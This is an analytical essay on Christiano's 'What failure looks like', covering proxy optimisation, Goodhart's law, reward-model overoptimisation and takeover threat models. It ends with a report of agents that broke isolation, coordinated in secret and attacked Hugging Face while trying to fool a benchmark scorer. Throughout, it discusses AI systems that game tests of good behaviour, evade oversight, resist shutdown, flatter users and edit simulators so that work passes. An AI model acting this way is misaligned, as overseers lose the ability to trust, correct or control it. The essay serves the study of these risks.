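# Where the decisive moment falls in Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like"

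## The two stories and three meanings of "decisive moment"

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, posted on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 17 March 2019, is a short essay that tells two connected stories about how advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. In the slow story, subtitled "going out with a whimper", society hands its decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, until people's wishes no longer determine what happens. In the sudden story, "going out with a bang", systems that seek power for themselves behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing together, and then stop behaving well.

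Christiano was leading alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote "What failure looks like". He held that job from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, which announced in September 2026 that he had joined its board. The Foundation also credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their output. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By his own account, none of the concerns in the essay were new. Its contribution was to place them in a world that AI has already changed a great deal before anything goes badly wrong.

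### The picture Christiano argues against

The essay opens with what Christiano calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thinks failure probably won't look like that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more careful version of this image. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts with years of ordinary automation. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but smarter versions make fewer mistakes, so the public naturally concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a much more general system and tests it in a closed environment. It behaves well there, so the researchers let it out, and it kills everyone, including them.

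Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. The AI need not have planned this from the start. In one of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody can stop it if it already has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and otherwise it may hide the idea until it has one.

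In the comments under the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Bostrom's sequence maps rather neatly onto the sudden story, and Zack M. Davis described that story as the classic treacherous turn, but happening piecemeal across many systems in society instead of inside one machine. That seems right. The slow story departs further from Bostrom, because it has neither the single machine nor the turn.

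### Terms and assumptions

Both stories start from the same unsolved problem, intent alignment. Christiano had defined it a year earlier in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which says an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motive and not competence, so a highly capable AI can still be unaligned. If an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, Christiano counts it as aligned because it was trying to do the right thing.

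Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, partly because nobody quite knows how to apply a word like "motive" to a trained model. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system wants whatever its training rewarded, and points to humans, whom evolution optimised for reproduction but who want many other things.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they can't easily measure. For example, reported crime is a proxy for actual crime, and wealth on paper is a proxy for real control over resources. An influence-seeking system tends to behave in ways that preserve and extend its own control over what happens. Christiano's examples of influence-seeking are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

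A Vox article misread "influence" as skill at swaying people. Carl Shulman objected to that reading in the comments, and Christiano agreed, adding that control of the military was a central example of what he had meant.

The answer to "when?" also depends on the essay's assumptions about the world. The first is that people have failed to solve intent alignment. Christiano assumed this failure for the essay but did not predict it. He said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

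He also assumes broad deployment. He never says how broad in the essay, but Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, takes him to mean that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), supports that reading. In it he imagines a world in which, before anything bad happens, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war.

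Christiano says that faster progress makes both problems worse, but that he is scared even if the world has several years. If takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) is fast enough, he expects events to look more like the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, because there would be less time to spread AI through the economy. The same basic problems would then occur inside one AI laboratory. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought that image still quite plausible, for instance if plenty of computing hardware were already available when researchers found the last missing idea.

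Christiano now worries more about speed. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration leads to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The acceleration would come from automated AI research, which he thinks could arrive anywhere from several months to several years from now. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's view that full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the nearly decade-old design behind current language models. His 2019 caveat implies that progress this fast would be closer to the picture he was arguing against.

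### The two stories in brief

The slow story starts from the limits of trial and error. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than any person could. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that pursue profit, fewer complaints or the appearance of solved problems. For a while, people notice the distortions and improve these proxies, but eventually this work also becomes too complex for human reasoning and is done by trial and error. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites can't agree on whether anything is wrong, because people really are getting richer and the damage looks a lot like ordinary corporate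 lobbying. Human values end up as one of the weaker forces shaping society.

The slow story is slow in the sense that no single step in it is abrupt, but it may not take long. Christiano said in the comments that Part I is misleading about this. It describes the last period in which people could have done something, and an onlooker might find that period pretty brief. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048–2049. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow the loss of control by on the order of a year.

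The sudden story starts in training, which searches over huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such policies, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. At first these systems make money, give reasonable advice and look harmless. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs, and people deal with the failures they can see. Meanwhile, people come to depend so much on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed at about the same time.

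That changes the incentives, and influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. It differs from a normal accident because powerful influence-seeking systems are still around afterward and people probably can't get rid of them. In another version, without bloodshed, leaders find one day that they no longer control the institutions they nominally run.

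The two stories are set in the same world. Christiano describes the second as a rapid transition out of the conditions of the first, and he does not sharply distinguish between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

### What "decisive" can mean

Discussions of existential risk often include a decisive moment in the definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as a representative of the conventional view and also describes an "accumulative" type of risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

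A gradual catastrophe can still have a decisive moment. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, for example, ends in a triggering event and an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose control through incremental AI development, quotes Bostrom's 2002 remark that a "whimper" may take a long time to play out while near-term choices settle whether the world goes down that track. On that view, the outcome could be decided long before the damage is visible.

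"Decisive moment" might mean three things. The first is the point after which resistance would no longer succeed, even if people understood the situation and tried. The second is open defection, when systems visibly switch from serving their overseers to acting against them. The third is recognition, when people realise what has happened.

In Bostrom's scenario, the three moments sit close together: the AI becomes strong enough, it strikes, and everyone finds out. Christiano's bloodless version separates them. Military leaders notice the problem when they issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same automated institutions and fails in the same way. So resistance had become futile at some earlier date, possibly on a day when nothing remarkable happened.

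*What failure looks like* has the following to offer on each moment, with Christiano's own words in quotation marks.

| Moment | Slow story | Sudden story |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance would no longer succeed | No named point. Human control "gradually becomes less and less effective"; people "ultimately lose any real ability" to influence society's course. | A named point: "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". |
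| Systems openly turn | No single turn. Proxies "come apart" over time, and "eventually" large-scale repairs meet opposition from the systems' combined optimisation. | Past that point, influence-seeking systems "stop behaving in the intended way", probably in a period of "heightened vulnerability". |
| People notice | There "may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure; many have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". | Probably "lots of obvious destruction"; in the bloodless version, leaders find that an order "is ignored". |

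The line about there being no discrete point is only about when people recognize that things have gone wrong. There could still be a particular year after which no coalition could have turned things round, even if nobody could have named it at the time, or the ability to correct course could decline gradually without any such year. The phrase "ultimately lose any real ability" describes the end of the process but doesn't specify which of these happens. Clarke noted in 2020 that, since AI doesn't directly cause human extinction in the slow story, the story is an existential risk in itself only if the bad state of affairs becomes permanent, and that the essay isn't very clear about why people couldn't correct it in time.

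Christiano thinks the point where everything got out of control matters most. Shulman had complained that the essay left readers thinking no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the sudden story, but he would place the blame earlier, because by the time they are killing everyone, "the ship is so sailed".

For the sudden story, the relevant row of the table is the first, and passing that point is not yet a catastrophe. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that even his optimistic futures include a time when AI systems acting together could take over. In those futures, people wait to pass that point until they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try. After that point, people no longer have a chance to survive being wrong about this.

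The threshold is also hard to locate. Richard Ngo, returning to the essay later, complained that it gave him no way to tell a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one. He asked whether AI systems would need control of the military or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. He couldn't find answers, and he lowered his credence in the scenario.

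## How proxies displace human goals in the slow story

*What failure looks like* uses policing as an example. The proxies for public safety are reported crimes, complaints, and how secure residents say they feel. AI systems improve these numbers for years, but eventually they do it by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens, so that people feel safe when they aren't.

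### Why measurable goals win

The process starts with feedback. If a police force changes its patrol routes, it can see within weeks whether reported burglaries fell and keep the routes that worked. It can't learn as quickly whether it prevented any burglaries, because a burglary that nobody reports leaves the same figures as one that never happened. Telling the two apart requires understanding why the number changed. Trial and error can improve the number quickly without that understanding, but it works poorly for achieving what people care about.

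Machine learning makes this worse because it searches a wider range of strategies. Some would prevent burglaries, and others would only discourage people from reporting them. If training rewards a lower number of reported burglaries, it rewards both kinds of strategy.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI would make this problem worse, since organisations already optimise what is easy to measure. He thought the weakness belonged to current machine learning, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano mostly agreed about AI in general, but replied that "ML" largely means a few techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or pick whatever they predict will work. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and didn't claim that every possible AI would have this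 bias. He added that overcoming the bias would, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

I think Christiano's last point is the important one. A system may be capable of working for real safety, but somebody still has to train it to do so, and that requires a signal that distinguishes safety from the appearance of safety. John Maxwell suggested also searching over measurements and keeping the ones that generalise best. That might help a good deal, but people would still need a way to recognise good generalisation.

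Police forces would adopt these systems because the numbers improve. People are better off for a while in the slow story, so the early results may be real. The forces then hand over more decisions, until the systems may be making all of them.

Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future AI catastrophe or just current events, since he thought society had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything outside a short feedback loop. He thought the problem was quite bad before machine learning existed, and that existing systems had made it much worse. Christiano doesn't deny this history, and expects machine learning to amplify existing pressures on institutions. But if the problem is old, societies have also lived with it for a long time, so the slow story must explain why optimizing harder for the same flawed measures would make it catastrophic.

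### When optimising a flawed measure does harm

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It goes back to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The law leaves open whether optimising the measure merely stops helping or makes things worse, but the simplest mathematical model is more reassuring than the adage.

Let M = V + E, where M is an option's score, V is its true value and E is the error in the score. Suppose V and E are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean zero. Now take an option that scores 4. Since V and E played identical parts in producing the score, each contributed half of it on average, and the option's expected true value is 2. If the variances differ, the general formula is:

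expected V, given a score of m = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

With equal variances this is m/2, so an option scoring 10 has an expected value of 5. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so a police force is right to pick the patrol plan with the best burglary figures, even though those figures overstate how well the plan works.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. If c is the covariance of V and E, the fraction in the formula becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2c). They prove this for options above a very high threshold, provided the true value varies more than the error. True value then keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between score and value among the remaining options shrinks to zero. They call this benign. Among the precincts with the very best crime figures,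 the figures would be almost no help in identifying the safest precinct, but those precincts would still be safer than the rest.

Harder selection can do harm when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it falls back to the average for all options. Suppose a computer fault occasionally wipes out a precinct's records for a year. The precinct with the lowest crime figures in the country is then probably the one with the fault, and it is no safer than any other.

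This wastes effort, but it doesn't make anyone less safe than a random choice would. As long as the error is independent of the value, options that score above a threshold are never worse on average than options in general. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

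The strong form requires options that raise the measure by damaging the goal. This can happen even when everything follows a normal distribution. Suppose the error has four times the variance of the true value, and the correlation between them is −0.75. With Var(V) = 1, Var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction in the formula is −0.5/2, or −1/4. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1, and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of −2. Majka and El-Mhamdi's condition rules this case out because the error varies more than the value. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors go with the lowest values, and selecting on the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

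The slow story depends on this strong form. Intimidating people who complain produces it, because intimidation improves the crime figures while making residents less safe. Noise in the figures alone would never produce it. Whether optimisation finds such options depends on how widely it searches, which is why Christiano's point about machine learning matters so much to the argument.

### What happens when people optimise reward models

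Reinforcement learning from human feedback offers a direct test. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. To measure how this affects real quality, researchers use a larger model in place of people, so that they know the "true" score of every answer.

Leo Gao and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 and found that the true score first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original model, a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model's behaviour, and then declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much further optimisation can safely go with more preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion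 parameters on those labels. Each of these smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to prompts it had not seen.

The best achievable gain in true score grew roughly as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, so more data helps only very slowly. In the bare formula, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, only doubles the amount of optimisation the data can support and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the noiseless experiments, but Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

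Current reward models may not be in the worst case, where errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. However, their reassuring results assume that the errors are independent of the true value, and they warn that this is probably false. The standard precaution of penalising divergence from the original model offers little reassurance either, because they prove that with heavy-tailed errors a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than before.

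### Noticing and patching

Donald Hobson's comment on *What failure looks like* illustrates the period when people can still patch the proxies. In his example, an AI system tasked with reducing crime figures makes the crime report form longer. Fewer people finish the form, so the figures fall, but people quickly notice and stop it. Hobson thought the system would need many rounds of this before it found a method that nobody noticed, and that each public failure would make people more hesitant to deploy such systems. He expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

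OpenAI went through one such round after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The model had done well in offline tests, and the small share of users who tried it had seemed to like it. A few expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results.

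This is the early phase of the slow story on a small scale. The thumbs-up was a proxy for being helpful, and training made the model flatter users because flattery earned it. OpenAI fixed this quickly because anyone could see the flattery in their own conversations and because the company could bring back the old model. But before the release, OpenAI had relied on its measurements over the testers' vague unease, even though the unease turned out to be better evidence.

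*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophantic agreement as one way a model's proxy score can rise while its quality falls. It also reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

US police departments, most famously New York's, use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, CompStat initially made cities much safer, but it also led officers to under-report or misreport crimes and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. He adds that in New York reported crime was down 80% "one year", while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%.

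Clarke took both of these numbers from a podcast, so they may not be reliable. An 80% fall can't be the change in a single year, though it matches New York's cumulative fall in several serious crimes over the two decades after 1990. The criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the police figures against records the police didn't control, such as health department counts of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and concluded that the fall was largely real. Murders are also hard to hide, and the number in New York fell from more than 2,200 in 1990 to fewer than 500 in 2009.

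I would also trust the claim that officers distorted the figures. John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York police managers, many of whom described pressure to improve the figures and knew of colleagues who had changed crime reports. It is much easier for an officer to record a theft as lost property than to hide a murder. I would treat the 40% as an impression, since nobody arrived at it by counting crimes. The gap between 80% and 40% doesn't show that the pressure on the police left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, though Clarke thinks this plausible and may be right.

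Zimring's check worked because hospitals and insurers had no stake in the police figures. In Christiano's next step, people leave the patching itself to trial and error, which removes this kind of independence. Suppose a city deploys a second AI system to audit its police data. The auditor needs its own target, perhaps the number of discrepancies it finds or public confidence in the figures. It could meet the first by finding thousands of trivial discrepancies, or the second by reassuring people, without making the figures accurate.

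People disagree about how easily this would be caught. Clarke argued that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, and that machine-learning systems are harder to understand. Rohin Shah, commenting on his post, replied that such systems are much more interpretable than humans, so replacing individual officials with them needn't make things worse. He thought replacing a whole institution with one system probably would, but he expected AI to mostly replace individuals during the period when people could still prevent failure. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted that such systems are more interpretable than humans, since it seems easier to find out why a newspaper editor chose a front-page story than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post.

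A recent theoretical result gives another reason to think that patching would eventually stop working. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for fewer power outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about it, but the paper argues that there are far too many such tricks to list in advance.

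Their main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/p, where p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. The factor of 1/p is needed because a safe outcome may be unreachable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

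The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other, which is false of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than no agent at all, even when it pursues a poor proxy. The agent's objective is also fixed, whereas a police force can change its targets every year. I read the result as describing what happens once people stop correcting the proxies or can't keep up, but it doesn't establish that either will happen.

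Christiano doesn't imagine visible atrocities at this stage. In the comments, he said developers could probably train systems to avoid outcomes that people would find unacceptable on video, and that the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong. To see the problem, a person would have to understand facts about the situation that are too complicated for any human.

Shah somewhat expected people to solve the slow story by default. His main objection was that the story seemed to him to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, when people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. For example, an assistant could point an auditor to the altered crime reports, which the auditor could then look up. But Christiano lists helping people work out what is true as a hard-to-measure goal, and persuading them as the easy-to-measure counterpart. If developers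 train the assistant on whether people like its advice, they may get something closer to the GPT-4o update. Shah's remedy is therefore weakest where people can't check the advice themselves, which is where the slow story is most worrying.

### What could make the damage permanent

At the last step, the systems that people are trying to reform resist the change. Clarke broke this down into five mechanisms that could lock in a world run on bad proxies.

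Proxies first displace human goals through short-term incentives. A police department with a crime target and a limited budget does better by using a cheap predictive algorithm than by paying staff to think about bias. A chief who sees the harm still can't easily stop using it, because reported crime would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer. Companies and governments can't easily stop using AI either, because they would fall behind rivals if they alone gave it up.

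People who profit from the proxies also lobby to keep them, which is a form of regulatory capture. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to respond to the problems of the 2016 election.

Ambiguity makes agreement harder. Supporters of the system can point to every chart, since the charts show exactly what the systems are optimising, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better, and may be wrong. Clarke had used biased policing algorithms as an example of a bad proxy, and Shah asked whether people would really prefer to have only human bias if it meant higher crime and higher costs. Clarke conceded that choosing the algorithm might sometimes make sense.

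Dependency and deskilling make it harder to go back. Clarke compares AI to electricity, which people probably wouldn't give up even if researchers found that using it would make the distant future worse. They would look for modifications and attack the research instead. Once AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would also close most of the schools that train people for those jobs. A city that had automated its police for a generation might have nobody left who knew how to run a police force.

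In the remaining mechanism, the systems themselves oppose being switched off. If a city switches off the systems that keep its residents' reported sense of security high, that measure falls, so a system optimising it would do better by preventing the switch-off. It might manipulate what people see so that they never realise anything is wrong, or it might resist openly. How far it would go depends on how general it is. A narrow system that minimises each day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system could divide its opponents, cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of a reform movement.

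Clarke isn't quite consistent about which of these would be permanent. His summary says both dependency and opposition would be, but later he writes as though everything short of opposition only delays correction and makes it harder. I think incentives, capture and ambiguity can only delay it, because people could still act once they agreed that the harm was bad enough to justify the sacrifices needed to stop it. Delay can still be serious. In climate change, which Clarke uses as an example of all three, some of the damage became irreversible while people were arguing, though this was because of the physics of the climate.

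Dependency is harder to classify. People can reopen medical schools and retrain police officers if they have enough time and the society survives the change. If it wouldn't survive, dependency could end correction without any opposition. In Clarke's example, farming communities grew too large to live by hunting and gathering and lost the skills for it, so they couldn't easily go back even if farming had made their lives worse. Opposition could end correction more directly, by defeating each attempt. Clarke's closest precedent for this is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Shah, too, thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

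In a later clarification, which a commenter quoted under *What failure looks like*, Christiano described the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called power-seeking the main way the problem gets locked in. If he is right, optimising crime figures won't make the damage permanent by itself. Lasting damage would require systems that act to keep their influence, like the ones in the sudden story.

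## What precedes the threshold in the sudden story: useful behaviour, hidden selection and small failures

In the sudden story, training accidentally produces systems that seek power, and for years they look like good products.

### How training could select for influence

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Erich Grunewald said he found the first step of this confusing, because training responds only to how well a policy does on its objective, so it shouldn't matter whether the policy also gains influence. Christiano answered with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy could reason that it needs a low loss (the error score that training pushes down) to get paperclips, and so get one. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, could then select it.

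Training in this example rewards a low loss, not influence. The policy has its own reason to achieve a low loss, because training would alter a policy that did badly, and the altered policy might not make paperclips. Almost any aim could replace paperclips, as long as it extends far enough beyond the training run to make waiting worthwhile. A policy that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to wait.

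Some made-up numbers show why a good score can't separate the two kinds of policy. Suppose 100 candidate policies are competent enough to get a low loss. Ten of them simply do what the developers want, and the other 90 have some long-run aim of their own. If the developers keep every policy with a low loss, they keep all 100, and influence-seekers still outnumber straightforward policies by nine to one. In general:

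odds after selection = odds before selection × (pass rate of influence-seekers / pass rate of straightforward policies)

Here both pass rates are 100%, so selection changes nothing.

The outcome then depends on how likely influence-seeking policies are before selection, which Christiano says he doesn't know. He worries because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is narrower, so influence-seekers may be more common among possible policies. This argument is weak by itself because it relies on how many such policies could exist, and training doesn't draw from them at random.

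Christiano's reason for reassurance starts from the fact that training gradually modifies policies that already work. An early model is too simple to work out that a good score today would mean more paperclips in 2060, so a long-run aim wouldn't improve its score. A rough grasp of the intended task would. By the time the model can plan that far ahead, it may already be roughly doing the right thing. But a rough grasp can still be improved, and Christiano argues that once a model is sophisticated enough, making it slightly more influence-seeking would be just as good a modification as making it understand the goal slightly better. So a lot depends on whether the model gets the goal nearly right before it gets good at strategy.

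Jan Kulveit suggested that developers could suppress influence-seeking in part by penalising computation, since it may take more computation than straightforward behaviour. The paperclip policy, for example, has to work out what its trainers want and also keep track of why it is going along with them. Kulveit offered this as a reason for careful optimism, and didn't know whether it would keep working as systems grew. The extra computation could be small, though, since "score well for now" is a short thought that a policy needn't repeat at every step. Developers also have good commercial reasons to let their models think for longer.

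John Maxwell raised a different doubt, citing a boat-racing game in which an AI system learned to keep collecting power-ups and never completed the race properly. He asked why, if pleasing the developers is the best way to get influence, the boat didn't finish the race so that they would trust it and leave the game running. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection, with randomness at the lowest level, rather than about a system reasoning its way from a specified goal to influence. On that view the boat is a poor test, because it's a simple agent doing what its score rewarded.

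Christiano thinks training could produce influence-seekers almost all of the time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it, though he considers this less likely than not.

### Rewarding systems that seem nice

A developer who knew all this would judge systems on their behaviour as well as their scores, and give more responsibility to those that seem nice and straightforward. Christiano argues that this just makes seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence.

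The formula shows how testing for good character could backfire. Suppose there are 90 influence-seekers and 10 straightforward policies, and the developer adds a test that influence-seekers fail two times in three and straightforward policies fail one time in ten. That leaves 30 influence-seekers and 9 straightforward policies, so the odds fall from nine to one to about three to one. Now suppose the influence-seekers learn what the test looks for. All 90 pass, while one straightforward policy in ten still fails because it was attending to the job rather than the test. The odds rise to ten to one. Christiano warns that unless people are really careful about how they test for niceness, they can make things worse, since an influence-seeker would aggressively game whatever standard they used.

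Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and thinks they work only while the suppressor knows more than the influence-seeker. A bank can catch a dishonest clerk as long as its auditors understand the accounts better than he does. If the clerk understands them better, he can keep to transactions nobody checks, and he may eventually be advising the auditors on what to check. Similarly, AI systems that could outthink an immune system might avoid it, or compromise it and gain more influence.

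If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system too. But they would build the automated overseers with the same methods, so training could select for influence-seeking in them as well. Christiano thinks the same thing could happen if engineers built an automated company by trial and error, keeping whatever seemed to work, so his argument doesn't depend on the details of machine learning.

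In the comments, Christiano wrote that most plausible ways for a system to corrupt the sensors people rely on pass through intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption and training could penalise them. He expected this safeguard to break down eventually, but quite late. He also thought that people might prevent some influence-seeking from emerging by not optimising whole systems end to end, because they would then better understand the systems' reasoning.

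### Small failures and missing warnings

In the sudden story, the period before the threshold should therefore look fairly ordinary. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, people come to rely on them, and occasionally one fails badly. In one of Christiano's examples, a law enforcement system abruptly starts seizing resources and resists when people detect its bad behaviour and try to decommission it. People generally understand that this can happen, but they find it hard to estimate the systemic risk, and reducing it may be expensive. So they may do little until they get a clear warning shot, a failure serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough to survive.

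Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

A medium-sized failure is often a small one that nobody stopped, so the good practice of stopping small failures also leaves fewer medium-sized ones. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts moving money into accounts it controls. If the auditors catch this at $10,000, the company tightens its payment rules and carries on. If they catch it at $10 billion, there will be hearings and probably new laws. Better auditing catches more cases early, so fewer grow large enough to prompt hearings and laws.

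Whether that is a problem depends on what the company fixed. If it found out why training had produced an agent that diverts money, and changed the training, then the lack of further incidents is good news. If it only tightened the payment rules, the agent would still divert money given another opening. Repairs like this could also select for agents that wait, by removing the ones that misbehave when they are likely to get caught.

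Not every influence-seeking system would wait. The commenter niplav pointed out that systems would have a reason to turn early, to act before the others, and that early attempts would make people more likely to respond. If weaker systems often misjudged their chances, people would see failed attempts and could learn from them. niplav left open whether premature attempts would become rarer smoothly or suddenly as systems got more intelligent. The paradox would be much worse if the change were sudden, because the warnings would stop just as the systems became capable of succeeding.

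### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a useful test of the story because outside investigators read a large share of what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident involving AI agents run by OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.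 OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but one of the stuck agents set up a message board inside a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

The agents' apparent motive was to understand the benchmark's scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general way to work out the hidden data for any task. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got the data, so they searched for information about it, hoping to fool it. The investigators had an AI model classify the main motive of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, but had little time to check the labels. The model classified about 60 as trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The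 effort to fool the scorer was pointless, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used never checked the method.

OpenAI's training records give some support to Christiano's selection argument. OpenAI found that over one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but it sometimes earned reward, so training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have contributed to the attack.

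However, the reinforced behaviour helped the agents score well on the current task, which makes them more like Maxwell's boat than the paperclip policy. OpenAI uses the same boat game to illustrate what went wrong. A patient influence-seeker would have done well on the tasks it could solve, accepted failure on the rest and kept its access, since attacking an outside company during a test makes people less likely to trust it with more. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which suggests that its behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

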